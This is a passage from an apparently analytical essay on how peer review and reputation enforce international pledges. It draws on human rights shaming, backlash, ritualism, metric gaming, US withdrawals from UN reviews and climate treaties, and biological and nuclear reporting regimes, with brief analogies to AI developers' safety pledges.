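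Terman and Voeten think a friend's criticism is influential because the friend had a reason to stay silent. Speaking up shows that it cares enough about the issue to risk the relationship. This makes the dilemma hard to solve through the design of an agreement. An AI agreement could require every member to ask each state under review at least one critical question. Allies would then find criticism less awkward, but their questions would reveal less about what they actually objected to.

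They argue that a government learns from a review which conduct would endanger which partnerships, whereas in the usual reputational argument a breach lowers its standing with everyone. If Saudi Arabia's allies say nothing about its treatment of dissidents, for example, its leaders learn that the relationship is safe and may carry on more confidently than before. A review could then lead them to expect less harm from a breach.

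Human rights campaigners have long relied on friendly governments to put pressure on abusers. Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, wrote in 2018 that one purpose of naming and shaming had been to persuade Western governments to press others to curb abuses, and that this was becoming less effective. If he is right, campaigners can still expose a breach, but it is harder to find a government that will act on it.

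Ordinary citizens may care less than officials about who is criticizing their country. In Tingley and Tomz's experiments, foreign criticism of American climate policy had about the same effect whether or not it came from allies. The governments Terman and Voeten studied have alliances and arms contracts to protect, but a voter reading a short news item may not be thinking about those relationships.

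### When abuse increases after criticism

Backlash occurs when criticism makes the criticised conduct worse or increases support for it at home. A government may commit more of the same abuse, or switch to a kind that outsiders are less likely to notice. Its citizens may also rally behind their leader. Worse conduct and greater domestic support need separate evidence because either can occur without the other. For example, a president can win votes by defying foreigners without imprisoning anyone new.

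Hafner-Burton provided the best-known evidence that abuse itself can increase after criticism. She studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, counting Amnesty's press releases and reports, human rights articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission. She measured political terror on a scale from 0 to 8 and violations of political rights, such as abuses of the electoral process, on a scale from 0 to 6. She estimated how each changed in the year after criticism, adjusting for earlier abuse, wealth, population, democracy, war and treaty membership.

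Political terror rose after criticism by Amnesty, by a statistically significant but tiny amount. Moving from the least criticism in the data to the most would raise the terror score by about 0.1 points the following year, or by about 0.4 points in the long run if the criticism continued indefinitely. Terror also tended to rise after criticism by the press, by the Commission or by several sources at once, but chance could explain those results.

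Some results for individual abuses were clearer. Torture and disappearances both rose significantly as more of the three sources criticised a country. On a torture scale from 0 to 2, the difference between criticism from no source and from all three was about 0.14 points. Terror was also significantly higher five years after criticism, but not after ten.

Violations of political rights, by contrast, tended to fall a little after criticism, although chance could again explain the main estimates. Hafner-Burton concluded that after criticism governments often reform their laws or hold elections while continuing, or even increasing, their use of terror.

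The obvious objection is that critics speak up when a country is already getting worse. Hafner-Burton tried to address this with instrumental variables, which are characteristics that should affect how much criticism a country attracts but not how it behaves. These included the size of a country's military and the share of UN General Assembly votes it missed. The estimate for terror was still positive but far from statistically significant, and the instruments were too weak to predict criticism reliably. Military size is also a debatable choice, since a larger military may make it easier for a government to repress people.

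Closer monitoring could also account for some of the increase in terror that Hafner-Burton recorded. Her scores came from annual US State Department reports, which are among the sources that Fariss thinks became stricter over time. Hafner-Burton acknowledged that reporting problems might explain her results, and noted that governments might have used still more terror if nobody had criticised them.

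Her main example, Nigeria, includes two different cases. General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993, had the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists hanged in 1995 despite American and European pressure. Amnesty, the Western press and the UN condemned his government. Abacha minded the bad publicity enough to issue a book and a video blaming it on "instruments or tools of foreign propaganda". He also held local elections, but his forces terrorised people to keep them from voting.

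After Abacha's death, Nigerians elected Olusegun Obasanjo, who opened inquiries into past abuses and began to restructure the police. Political rights improved sharply, but almost 1,000 people died within a few months, mainly in ethnic and local fighting. Annual scores would show better political rights and continued terror under both men, but only Abacha was using violence to offset his concessions. Much of the violence under Obasanjo was beyond his control.

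This evidence is too weak to support the claim that condemnation generally makes governments more abusive, and other research contradicts that claim. Jacqueline DeMeritt (2012) linked criticism by human rights organisations and the UN to fewer killings by governments, and Schmidt's lottery study found no sign of worse conduct after routine reviews.

A narrower and more convincing claim is that a leader who fears losing power may respond to publicity with violence if the publicity encourages opponents, especially near an election. In 2008, Robert Mugabe's supporters in Zimbabwe beat and tortured opposition members until their candidate, Morgan Tsvangirai, withdrew from the presidential election. Foreign criticism may have made Mugabe feel more threatened, but even without it he had a strong reason to attack an opponent who might defeat him.

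### Switching to another kind of abuse

Conrad and DeMeritt developed the argument that governments replace one abuse with another. Their 2013 chapter *Unintended Consequences* examined whether advocacy against torture affected violations of "empowerment rights", such as free speech and assembly. *Repression Substitution* (2019) looked at how governments shift between abuses when the UN shames them. Leaders who rely on repression use it to deal with problems such as protest movements. If criticism makes one method harder to use, they may look for another that does the same job.

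A government criticized for one abuse may switch to a less visible one. It might stop beating prisoners and deprive them of sleep instead, which leaves fewer marks. It might also stop imprisoning opponents and let unofficial militias threaten them, so that it can deny responsibility. Reviewers who check only the original complaint would record a success. The same could happen if reviewers of an AI pledge checked only publicly released models, because a developer could keep a risky model for internal use.

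Case studies make this plausible. Hafner-Burton, drawing on an article by James Ron (1997), cites Israel as a state that adjusted its methods under scrutiny. Kinzelbach and Lehmann likewise warn that governments may make concessions on some rights and then clamp down on others.

In *Testing for Negative Spillovers* (2021), Anton Strezhnev, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons challenged the statistical evidence that governments respond to criticism by swapping one kind of misconduct for another. They pointed out that criticism could separately cause one kind of conduct to improve and another to get worse, so the two changes together don't establish a swap, as researchers often conclude.

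Averages can suggest substitution even when few governments are offsetting a reform with more abuse. Suppose the UN condemns 100 governments, and afterwards 40 hold elections they had been delaying and 30 torture more people. If 25 of the 30 that tortured more held no election, those 25 cannot have been using torture to cancel out an electoral reform.

Even if all 30 had also held elections, that would not show that the UN's attention was the cause. A popular uprising might have forced each government to call a vote, frightened it into torturing its opponents, and drawn the UN's attention.

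Strezhnev and colleagues showed that the two correlations establish substitution only if criticism affects the second abuse solely by changing the first. That is hard to believe when the criticism is broad. An Amnesty report on rigged elections may also mention torture, and it may anger the security services or embolden protesters. The researchers re-examined two prominent findings with methods that allow criticism to affect the second abuse directly, and found weak evidence of substitution in both.

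Substitution may still happen despite their criticism, but researchers need to trace how the change in one abuse led to the change in the other, for example through police orders or interviews. Some of the broader evidence, such as Kaire's finding on torture designed to escape detection, also counts against concealment.

A shift from one abuse to another can also leave people better off. If a government that used to kill its opponents now imprisons them instead, fewer people die. A fair assessment would count both the deaths avoided and the new prisoners. Substitution cancels out the benefit of criticism only if the new abuse does at least as much harm as the old one, and studies that only track whether each abuse rose or fell cannot establish that.

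### Rallying behind the leader

Leaders can sometimes turn foreign criticism to their advantage. Kinzelbach and Lehmann write that criticism can backfire when a government develops an effective "counter-frame", a story that undermines the critics' right to speak. A common counter-frame is that former colonial powers are interfering again. Citizens who might have objected to the abuse then hear the criticism presented as an insult to their country.

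Jack Snyder explains this through group emotions in *Backlash against Human Rights Shaming* (2019). Criticism that presents a national or religious practice as shameful can humiliate people who identify with the group, including many who have done nothing wrong. They may respond with anger, which leaders who benefit from the practice can organise. Snyder is most concerned that the resistance will last. If it becomes established in mass movements, popular ideology and institutions, campaigners may end up further from their goal than when they started.

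Snyder mentions Uhuru Kenyatta, who became Kenya's president in 2013 while facing charges at the International Criminal Court over violence after an earlier election. Kenyatta and his running mate, William Ruto, whom the court had also charged, portrayed the case as foreign interference. They also brought together two large ethnic groups that had been on opposite sides of the violence, so resentment of the court was only one possible reason for their victory. A criminal trial is also a much greater threat to a politician than a critical report.

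Terman puts more weight on relations between states. When the critic is a rival, people at home can easily believe that it wants to weaken their country, and they may reward a leader who refuses to give in. According to UChicago News' *When does shaming work*, she had found that shaming was often counterproductive when she worked for an organisation focused on women in Muslim-majority countries.

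The two theories suggest different remedies. A friend could deliver the same message more safely if the problem is who is criticising. If the problem is humiliation, even a friend would do better to criticise a specific decision than a whole culture.

The condition for deterrence used earlier can include this reaction. Let *B* be the political support that leaders gain at home by defying their critics. Review then deters a breach when

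*p* × *r* × (*L* − *B*) > *G*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader would lose 20 units from an ally's criticism and regain 2 by defying it, for a net loss of 18. If the leader would lose 3 from a rival's criticism and gain 9 by defying it, the net gain would be 6. This is the only case in which better review would weaken enforcement, because *p* and *r* would then multiply a gain, and more publicity would make the breach more attractive.

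Chinese state media often report foreign criticism of the country's human rights record, even though they could easily suppress it. In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones argued that the authorities pass on criticism when it helps them, particularly when it comes from a geopolitical opponent and they can present it as an attack on the nation.

A real meeting between President Barack Obama and the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, took place while a public opinion survey was under way in China. This let the researcher test the effect on citizens by comparing people interviewed before and after the meeting. Those interviewed afterwards expressed more satisfaction with the level of democracy in China.

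The timing of the meeting was unrelated to who answered the survey on which day, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of the government's supporters and critics. But people interviewed during a diplomatic quarrel might have been more careful about what they said. Satisfaction with democracy also differs from support for repression in Tibet, and the study cannot show that the government treated Tibetans worse because its citizens were more content.

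If Gruffydd-Jones is right, the Chinese government has considerable control over which foreign criticism its citizens notice. Reviewers may publish a balanced report in Geneva, but state media can select the passage that sounds most like an American attack. Careful criticism from a country that China cannot portray as hostile might never reach the public.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested the more general claim that people hold their opinions more firmly after seeing evidence against them. They ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. For two of them, they recruited participants through an online marketplace for paid tasks, and for the third they used a nationally representative American sample. Guess and Coppock found no backlash, even among people whose existing views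 should have made it most likely.

Their results count against the idea that people instinctively reject unwelcome facts, so a factual report on a broken promise need not harden opinion. But the experiments did not involve foreign condemnation, and someone can accept an economist's finding about the minimum wage and still resent criticism from a rival government.

In Tingley and Tomz's study, even a message that the United States should be ashamed of its climate record did not make respondents rally behind their government. But that criticism came from many countries, and criticism from a single hostile government might have provoked a different reaction.

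Criticism from a rival can therefore strengthen a leader's support, most plausibly where the government controls the news and can present the criticism as an attack on the nation. Snyder's larger claim is that criticism can create lasting movements against reform. This is harder to test because it concerns changes over decades, and a survey taken a few days after a diplomatic meeting cannot confirm it or rule it out.

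### Outside criticism joined with pressure at home

Defiance is harder when the same complaint comes from inside the country. As Murdie and Davis found, shaming by human rights organisations helped only where many such organisations also worked inside the country or other outsiders applied pressure too. In essence, their results fit the model

improvement = *a* × *S* + *b* × *S* × *H* + *d* × *S* × *T* + other influences,

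where *S* is shaming by human rights organisations, *H* is their presence inside the country and *T* is pressure from third parties such as other governments. Here *a* is close to zero, while *b* and *d* are positive. If *H* and *T* are both zero, more shaming achieves nothing, however loud it becomes.

A study that ignored *H* and *T* would average over countries where shaming helped and countries where it did nothing, so its result would depend on which kind critics happened to target. This may partly explain why studies disagree, as Murdie and Davis's does with Hafner-Burton's, although those two also covered different years and measured criticism differently.

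Local groups could help by telling outsiders which demands are realistic, showing that the complaint is not merely foreign, and keeping up the pressure after the foreign press has moved on. In Chile, for example, local groups had raised the definition of torture as an issue before the UN committee did.

But such groups exist partly because governments let them. A government that allows human rights organisations to operate may already be more willing to improve than one that bans them, so *b* could include some of that willingness. Governments can also attack local critics as agents of foreign powers, as Abacha did. Open support from a rival state can make that accusation more believable and put the people it was meant to help in greater danger.

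Murdie and Davis's results suggest that pressure from other governments can make a campaign effective, but Terman and Voeten's suggest that the governments with the closest ties to the target will often hold back. Campaigners therefore have to persuade both the government that broke its promise and the partners who would rather not mention it.

Researchers also disagree about whether shaming works only in open societies. In *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2013), Cullen Hendrix and Wendy Wong linked shaming to better human rights practices in autocracies, but not in democracies or mixed regimes. They argued, much as Creamer and Simmons did about UN reports, that people in an autocracy learn more from foreign criticism than people in an open society do. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the view that shaming needs many local organisations, which are usually scarcer in autocracies. Hafner-Burton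 found no sign that democracies responded better or worse than other countries.

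## When states perform the review and change nothing

A government that wants to avoid both reform and a public quarrel can attend its review, thank the reviewers, accept their recommendations and carry on as before. The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of behaviour ritualism, in which people keep following a society's approved procedures after giving up on the goals those procedures are meant to serve.

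John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite later applied the idea to nursing homes in three countries. Operators rarely fought the inspectors, but usually agreed to a new policy and then followed it half-heartedly. Hilary Charlesworth, an international lawyer, saw a similar pattern in human rights. She told Völkerrechtsblog that people facing new rules often gave "a performance of compliance".

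Charlesworth and Emma Larking edited a book on ritualism in the Universal Periodic Review. In Allegra Lab's *Charlesworth and Larking discuss their new book*, they describe governments that take part in the reports and meetings but are indifferent to protecting human rights, or even reluctant to protect them.

This definition depends on motive, which outsiders cannot see. A government that has accepted a recommendation but changed nothing may lack the money to carry it out, lack enough control over its police, or be moving slowly.

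| | At the review | At home | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defiance | Refuses the recommendation or the whole review | The conduct continues openly | A higher cost for refusing |
| Ritualism | Accepts and reports | Little changes, although the government could act | Specific requests and outside checks |
| Incapacity | Accepts, perhaps reports late | Little changes because money, staff or control is missing | Funding and training |
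| Slow reform | Accepts and reports | Changes arrive in stages | Time and continued attention |

A government can fit several rows at once. Its justice ministry may want to end torture while its interior ministry only wants the review to be over.

### Signs of an empty review

One warning sign is a speakers' list full of friendly governments. *Recommendations, Rhetoric, and Reporting* (Beckstrand 2015) describes Oman's 2011 review, in which eleven governments, including Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iraq, spent much of their time thanking Oman and praising its constitution. Syria and Egypt recommended, among other things, that it "maintain its positive approach". Oman could accept this recommendation without doing anything, and no later reviewer could show that it had broken its word.

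A government that accepts nearly every recommendation may have faced an easy review. Beckstrand found that governments rejected more recommendations when campaigners had been more active, even after adjusting for the country's human rights record and the attention it got from other states. Campaigners may have provoked resistance, or they may have got harder questions onto the agenda, in which case the extra rejections were a sign of a more serious review.

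Reviewers have become somewhat more demanding. UPR Info's *The Butterfly Effect* reports that the share of recommendations asking for a specific action rose from 31 per cent in the first half of the second cycle to 39 per cent in the second half.

Another sign is a progress report that lists laws and plans but no results. In 2011 Switzerland recommended that Tajikistan protect freedom of expression. UPR Info counts the case among the review's successes because Tajikistan adopted a media law in 2013, but it does not report whether journalists could then publish more freely. A sincere government would also pass laws, so the law alone is weak evidence of whether a government is sincere. UPR Info writes that the real test is whether people's rights improve, and that the review's effect is hard to isolate because other human rights bodies often make the same recommendations. Reviewers can also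 become ritualists if they count the law as a success and move on.

Botswana is a more convincing case of ritualism. It received 33 recommendations on the death penalty over two reviews and accepted only two, both from Uruguay in 2013. One asked it to hold a public debate on the subject. Botswanan campaigners reported in 2015 that the government had done nothing about the debate. A debate costs little and does not require control over the police, so the government was probably able to hold one, though two years is a short time to judge by.

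### Pakistan's human rights commission

Pakistan's record shows how hard it can be to tell ritualism from slow reform. At Pakistan's first review in 2008, Egypt, Ireland and Britain recommended that it create a national human rights institution. Pakistan accepted, but its parliament did not pass the necessary law until June 2012, a few months before the second review.

At that review, eight governments raised the subject again. Egypt now asked Pakistan to give the institution enough resources to work effectively and independently. The commission finally began work in 2015, with a chairperson and six members.

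Pakistan's National Commission for Human Rights was operating when the country had its third Universal Periodic Review in 2017. But the members' terms ended in 2019, and the government left their posts empty for more than two years. It filled them in late 2021, about a year before the fourth review.

An observer of Pakistan's record would have seen a broken promise in 2011 and a law without a commission in 2013, and could reasonably have suspected ritualism in either year. By 2015 the record looked like slow reform, but by 2020 it was reasonable to suspect ritualism again. Reviewers who checked only whether Pakistan had created a commission would have missed the change between 2015 and 2020.

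The repeated recommendations may have helped keep Pakistan committed to the promise, especially since a different party took power in 2013. But Pakistan also had a financial motive, because from 2014 the European Union gave it trade preferences on condition that it implement human rights treaties.

### Improving only what reviewers measure

Reviewers can make ritualism harder by setting precise targets, but these encourage gaming, in which a government improves what reviewers measure and neglects the rest. A government judged by how many police officers it trains in human rights might run more courses but leave complaints of torture uninvestigated. Similarly, a company that has promised to publish safety reports can fill in the same template for every model.

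*The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from American schools. When officials judged elementary schools by the test results of certain grades, the schools moved better teachers into those grades from the others. In another study, teachers whose targets depended on the previous year's scores held back effort to leave room for improvement. Pledge and review could lead governments to hold back in the same way if every new pledge has to go further than the last, because doing their best now would give them a harder target later.

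Bisbee and colleagues then looked for gaming by governments. The Millennium Development Goals, which UN members adopted after a summit in 2000, included a target that every child should complete primary school by 2015, but no target for secondary school enrolment.

In their mathematical model, a leader divides a budget between primary schools, secondary schools and private favours for supporters, and keeps what is left. The leader has to give supporters just enough to stay in power. Outsiders then offer a reward for reaching a primary school target, which has one of three effects:

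- If the country already meets the target, nothing changes.
- If the target is higher but affordable, the leader raises primary schooling exactly to the target.
- If the target is too demanding, the leader ignores it.

Secondary schooling declines only in the second case. The extra primary schools please supporters, so the leader can spend less on secondary schools and favours without losing their support. In a made-up example, a leader spends 5 more units on primary schools and can then cut 2 from secondary schools and 1 from favours. Meeting the target costs the leader a net 2 units, so any reward above 2 makes it worthwhile.

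The model predicts that governments less accountable to their people will respond more, since they provided less schooling to begin with. Bisbee and colleagues tested this with enrolment figures for 1980 to 2010, in a study of 114 countries. The averages below give enrolment as a percentage of children of the official age, and can exceed 100 because some pupils are older or younger.

| | Before 2000 | From 2000 |
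|---|---|---|
| **All countries** | | |
| Primary | 96.1 | 102.6 |
| Secondary and higher | 58.7 | 72.2 |
| Gap | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| **Countries with income per person of $1,000 or less in 2000** | | |
| Primary | 80.7 | 95.5 |
| Secondary and higher | 31.7 | 43.4 |
| Gap | 49.0 | 52.1 |

Secondary and higher enrolment rose in both groups, so governments did not abandon those levels of education. The gap with primary enrolment widened only in the poorest countries, partly because most others had little room to raise primary enrolment. After adjusting for each country's own trend, aid and political system, Bisbee and colleagues found that the gap was larger from 2000 than otherwise expected. This difference was much smaller in democracies. In another test, government transparency mattered more than democracy.

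This suggests that secondary schooling lagged because of the target. But the goals applied everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and Bisbee and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. If governments had been moving money away from secondary and higher education, enrolment there should have grown more slowly after 2000, but they found no sign that it did. Such a shift would not necessarily be harmful either. In a country where few children finish primary school, moving money to primary schools from secondary schools that serve a small elite could leave most people better off.

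The qualities that make a target effective also make it easy to game. A vague goal is harder to game but less likely to change what a government does. An agreement could reduce gaming by varying what reviewers examine, but this would make reviews harder to compare.

### How the Doing Business ranking ended

The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index suffered from both gaming by governments and interference with the scores. Bank staff told researchers that governments picked the reforms that would raise their rank the most for the least effort. The rules allowed this, but a reform that raises a country's rank may do little for its economy.

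The worse problem was inside the Bank, which learned in June 2020 of irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions and later hired a law firm to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

The changes for China raised its rank seven places to 78th, according to the business magazine CFO. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, thanked its research director for doing his "bit for multilateralism". He told the investigators he had taken this to mean not angering China during the negotiations. Georgieva, who now heads the IMF, rejected the findings about her role, and the IMF's board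 reviewed them and kept her in her post.

A manipulated score can also harm the government being rated. NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report* quotes the finding that a senior official overruled the team and told it not to recognise three of Azerbaijan's reforms.

In September 2021, the World Bank (2021) announced that it was ending the ranking, saying that trust in its research was "vital". Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, had already warned that rankings were easy to manipulate. He wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the affair proved him right, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

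The Chinese case is more worrying for anyone designing a review, because the Bank needed money from a government it was grading. If the research director's account is right, the government was important enough to the Bank that it did not have to ask him for a better score.

### Why an empty promise may still matter

Charlesworth and Larking argue that a government's behavior can change when it has to explain itself in public at regular intervals, even if it joined the review with no intention of changing. They therefore do not think ritualism is necessarily a failure.

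An insincere promise can still help the government's critics at home. UPR Info notes that most recommendations repeat duties a state already has, so campaigners can present their demands as asking the government to keep its word. In Botswana, for example, they could ask why the promised debate had not taken place. UPR Info also reports that the review was decisive in giving gay and transgender activists a legitimate role in Viet Nam and Sri Lanka, and that coalitions formed around it have opened talks with governments on subjects as contentious as abortion. These claims come largely from people who take part in the review, and UPR Info exists to support it, but activists are well placed to know whether officials now agree to meet them.

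A promise may also outlast the government that made it. A new government can carry out an accepted recommendation without admitting that it has given in to foreigners, and reviewers will ask about it at the next session whoever is in office. Consistent with this, Pakistan's commission opened under a different government from the one that promised it.

But taking part can protect a government, which can cite its attendance and the recommendations it accepted as proof of good faith. Critics abroad may then turn to countries that look less cooperative. Botswana could say that it had accepted two recommendations on the death penalty, although neither asked it to stop executing people.

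To decide between these readings, reviewers need evidence that a sincere government would produce much more often than an insincere one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer initially thinks ritualism and slow reform equally likely. If 80 per cent of slow reformers and 60 per cent of ritualists pass a law after accepting a recommendation, seeing a law passed should raise the reviewer's estimate of the chance of sincere reform only from 50 to 57 per cent. If, among those that pass one, 70 per cent of reformers but only 10 per cent of ritualists then fund and staff the body it creates, seeing the money and staff should raise the estimate to about 90 per cent.

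Budgets and appointments are therefore better evidence than laws, and outcomes that outsiders can check are better still. Timing also helps, because a government that acts only in the months before each review is probably performing for the reviewers. A government that is serious about reform should also make progress in the years between reviews.

The defenders' argument needs a different test, because an insincere promise could still help people if campaigners can use it. Researchers would have to check whether legislators, judges or journalists cite the promise, and whether officials then do something they had refused to do. If campaigners are arrested for citing it, the promise has given them little protection.

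## Great powers and national security

Critics can cite a government's promise of reform even if it was insincere. If the government refuses to attend its review, they have no promise to cite, and a procedure that depends on cooperation may be unable to continue.

### The empty American seat

The United States took part in its first three Universal Periodic Reviews, including one in 2020, two years after President Trump first withdrew it from the Human Rights Council. He ended American engagement with the Council again in February 2025. By then, American diplomats had stopped contributing to the reviews of other countries, according to the advocacy group C-Fam's *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System*.

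The US government missed the 4 August 2025 deadline for its national report. On 28 August its mission in Geneva wrote to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, to say that it would not participate in its regular human rights review, due on 7 November (Report's *US tells UN it will snub regular rights review* (2025)).

The United States did not attend its scheduled review. A review cannot go ahead without the state concerned, so the Council adopted a decision without a vote. Raja (2025), in *UN*, reports that the Council regretted the American absence, called on the United States to resume cooperation, asked its own president to keep urging it to do so, and moved the review to November 2026.

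The harshest comments came from America's rivals. Cuba said the United States was afraid of the result, and China complained that the decision did not explicitly urge the United States to submit a report, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025). The European Union only regretted "any situation in which full engagement with the mechanism does not occur", including this one. *US snubs UN meeting on its human rights record* (2025) quotes a Western diplomat who called the US absence "a blessing in disguise for nervous NATO allies", because it spared them commenting on Trump's record. A State Department spokesperson dismissed the exercise, saying the United States would not be "lectured" by Council members such as Venezuela, China or Sudan.

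On 10 November 2026 the United States again stayed away from its review. The Council, again by consensus, regretted its "continued non-cooperation" and rescheduled the review for the session of 18–29 January 2027. A year earlier the Council had said it would consider appropriate action if the refusal continued, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Skips UN Periodic Rights Review* (2025). Human Rights Watch (2026) now wants the Council to ask Türk for a public briefing on human rights in the United States in March 2027. Diplomats doubted this would happen, since few governments want to confront Washington. One told Reuters that the plan was to "leave the door open and hope they come back in two years" (CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism*), around the end of Trump's term.

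Lane and Storey point out in *Achieving Universality* that the rules only commit the Council to addressing persistent non-cooperation "as appropriate" once it has exhausted all efforts at encouragement. The rules don't specify what should follow a second absence.

The boycott hardly reduced the chance of exposure (*p*). Campaigners had sent the UN nearly 200 submissions, UN documents showed that other governments planned to ask about abortion and the death penalty, and the press reported the US absence. But no government had to put its name to a recommendation, and American officials did not have to accept or refuse any, so the boycott mainly reduced the chance that someone who mattered would react (*r*).

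Eric Tistounet, a former secretary of the Council, thinks the damage could spread. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026) that the review system would be "in big trouble" if the leading global power stayed away without explaining why. No other government has skipped an entire review cycle so far, but only about a year has passed since the first American absence.

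The United States was powerful enough to refuse with few consequences, but power cannot be the whole explanation, because the country was just as powerful in 2020, when the same president sent a delegation. His second administration also saw nothing to gain from attending, and said that taking part would imply support for the Council.

### Why Israel came back

Israel cut ties with the Council in March 2012, after the Council ordered an investigation of Israeli settlements in the West Bank. It submitted no national report and did not appear for its review on 29 January 2013. The Council responded much as it later did to the United States. The Council's president said the decision would serve as "a precedent to be applied in all similar circumstances", according to UN News' *In face of non-cooperation, UN calls on Israel to take part*.

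Israel wrote in June that it wanted to re-engage, but it did not decide to attend until the last 48 hours before the new date, 29 October. Lazaroff, in *Israel agrees to return to UN Human Rights Council*, attributes the decision to pressure from Western governments, which feared that a boycott would undermine the whole review. In a personal letter, Germany's foreign minister reportedly warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu of "severe diplomatic damage" (The Local).

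The same governments also made concessions to Israel, agreeing not to speak under the Council's permanent agenda item on Israeli conduct in the Palestinian territories and to work for Israel's admission to the Western group of states in Geneva, according to the St. Louis Jewish Light's *Israel renews cooperation with U.N. Human Rights Council* (2013). Israel joined the group on 1 January 2014.

Israel's return is good evidence that friendly governments can bring a reluctant one back to a review. It is weaker evidence that reputation can enforce pledges, because Israel got a concession it had wanted for years, and other governments could conclude that a boycott is a useful way to bargain. At its next review, in 2018, Israel attended but accepted only 70 of 240 recommendations, and it then stayed away when the Council adopted the outcome.

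Germany and the United States pressed Israel hardest in 2013. Israel relied on American military aid and on American support at the UN, so a request from Washington carried weight. No government has comparable influence over the United States.

### Why Nicaragua did not

Nicaragua is far weaker than the United States and has fewer powerful friends than Israel, yet it has not come back either. It took part in its review in November 2024, delivering its remarks by recorded video, and received 279 recommendations from 88 governments. On 27 February 2025, after a UN expert group published a critical report, it announced that it was withdrawing from the Council's work. It never said which recommendations it accepted, and it missed the March session at which the Council was to adopt the outcome. The Council postponed the adoption, and did so again in October when Nicaragua was still absent. As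 of July 2026, the Council had not adopted the outcome.

The Council continued to scrutinise Nicaragua after the country left. In April 2025 it extended the expert group's mandate for two years, by 29 votes to 4 with 14 abstentions (Confidencial, *Extienden por dos años mandato del GHREN y aprueban resolución sobre Nicaragua*, 2025). The experts could not enter the country, but they drew on more than 2,300 interviews and named 54 officials they held responsible for serious abuses. The Council has created no such group for the United States, and according to CNA it has not directly criticised the American record.

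None of this has restrained Nicaragua's leaders. In September 2026 the National Assembly gave first approval to constitutional changes that abolish elections, according to Infobae's *Grupo de expertos de la ONU alerta que la rendición de cuentas* (2026). Daniel Ortega and Rosario Murillo, who rule as co-presidents, could lose power if they allowed free elections and open criticism, so they gain a great deal from abuse. In the earlier invented example, a small state with an expected loss of 16 kept its pledge because breaking it would have gained only 10. If the gain were 50, it would break the pledge, as the great power did. A weak government is easier to hurt, but that is not enough to restrain leaders who think their survival is at stake.

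### Leaving the climate agreements

A government can also avoid review legally by leaving the agreement that requires it. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Members could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, so he gave notice on 4 November 2019, and the withdrawal became final a year later. President Biden rejoined with effect from 19 February 2021. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered a second withdrawal, which took effect on 27 January 2026.

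On 7 January 2026, President Trump also ordered the United States to leave the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, and dozens of other international bodies. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after formal notice. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to return to the agreement would have to rejoin the convention too.

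The United States failed to submit its annual inventory of greenhouse gas emissions in April 2025, while it still belonged to both agreements.

Other governments criticised the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. At the G20 summit of July 2017 the other members declared the agreement "irreversible", and none of them left during the American absence. This counts against the fear that one great power's departure will lead many others to leave. But isolation in 2017 did not deter the second withdrawal, and may have made it less damaging to the American reputation. After two withdrawals, few governments would expect an American climate pledge to outlast the president who made it, so on Guzman's account the United States would lose little trust by breaking one.

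### Annual returns on biological research

Human rights reviews and climate reporting cover conduct that outsiders can often observe. Military research is harder to observe because governments hide it from rivals, and a government that holds back alone can give its rivals an advantage.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they expanded what they report. These reports, known as confidence-building measures, cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

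In most years until about 2020, fewer than half of the members filed a return, but roughly 100 of about 185 did in 2023. A small UN office collects and circulates the returns but does not check them, and many governments let only other members read theirs. Countries that don't file usually have little to declare or few officials to fill in the forms.

The Soviet case shows that a completed return can prove little. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987, and routine reporting let it look cooperative while it ran a huge secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only because Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

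Even a government that believes it is obeying the rules may have reasons to hide its research. Work on defences sometimes involves making or testing what an attacker would use, so it can look like a weapons programme. In September 2001 the New York Times journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed secret American projects of this kind, including a small germ factory built to see how easily terrorists could make one. American officials said the projects were defensive and legal. They also said that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason the government had rejected a draft inspection agreement that July.

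### Peer review of nuclear safety

States with secret weapons programmes accept peer review when it excludes those programmes. Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, covers only civil nuclear power plants on land. The convention's members include the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, all of which have nuclear weapons.

Every three years, each member of the Convention on Nuclear Safety writes a report on how it regulates its nuclear plants. Other members send written questions, and groups of countries then discuss the reports behind closed doors in Vienna. Each group records the challenges a country faces, and the country is supposed to describe its progress in its next report. The convention keeps the debates confidential and lets governments protect national security information. The first review meeting, in 1999, drew 45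 of the 50 members. About 80 of roughly 90 took part in 2023, a much higher rate than for the biological weapons returns.

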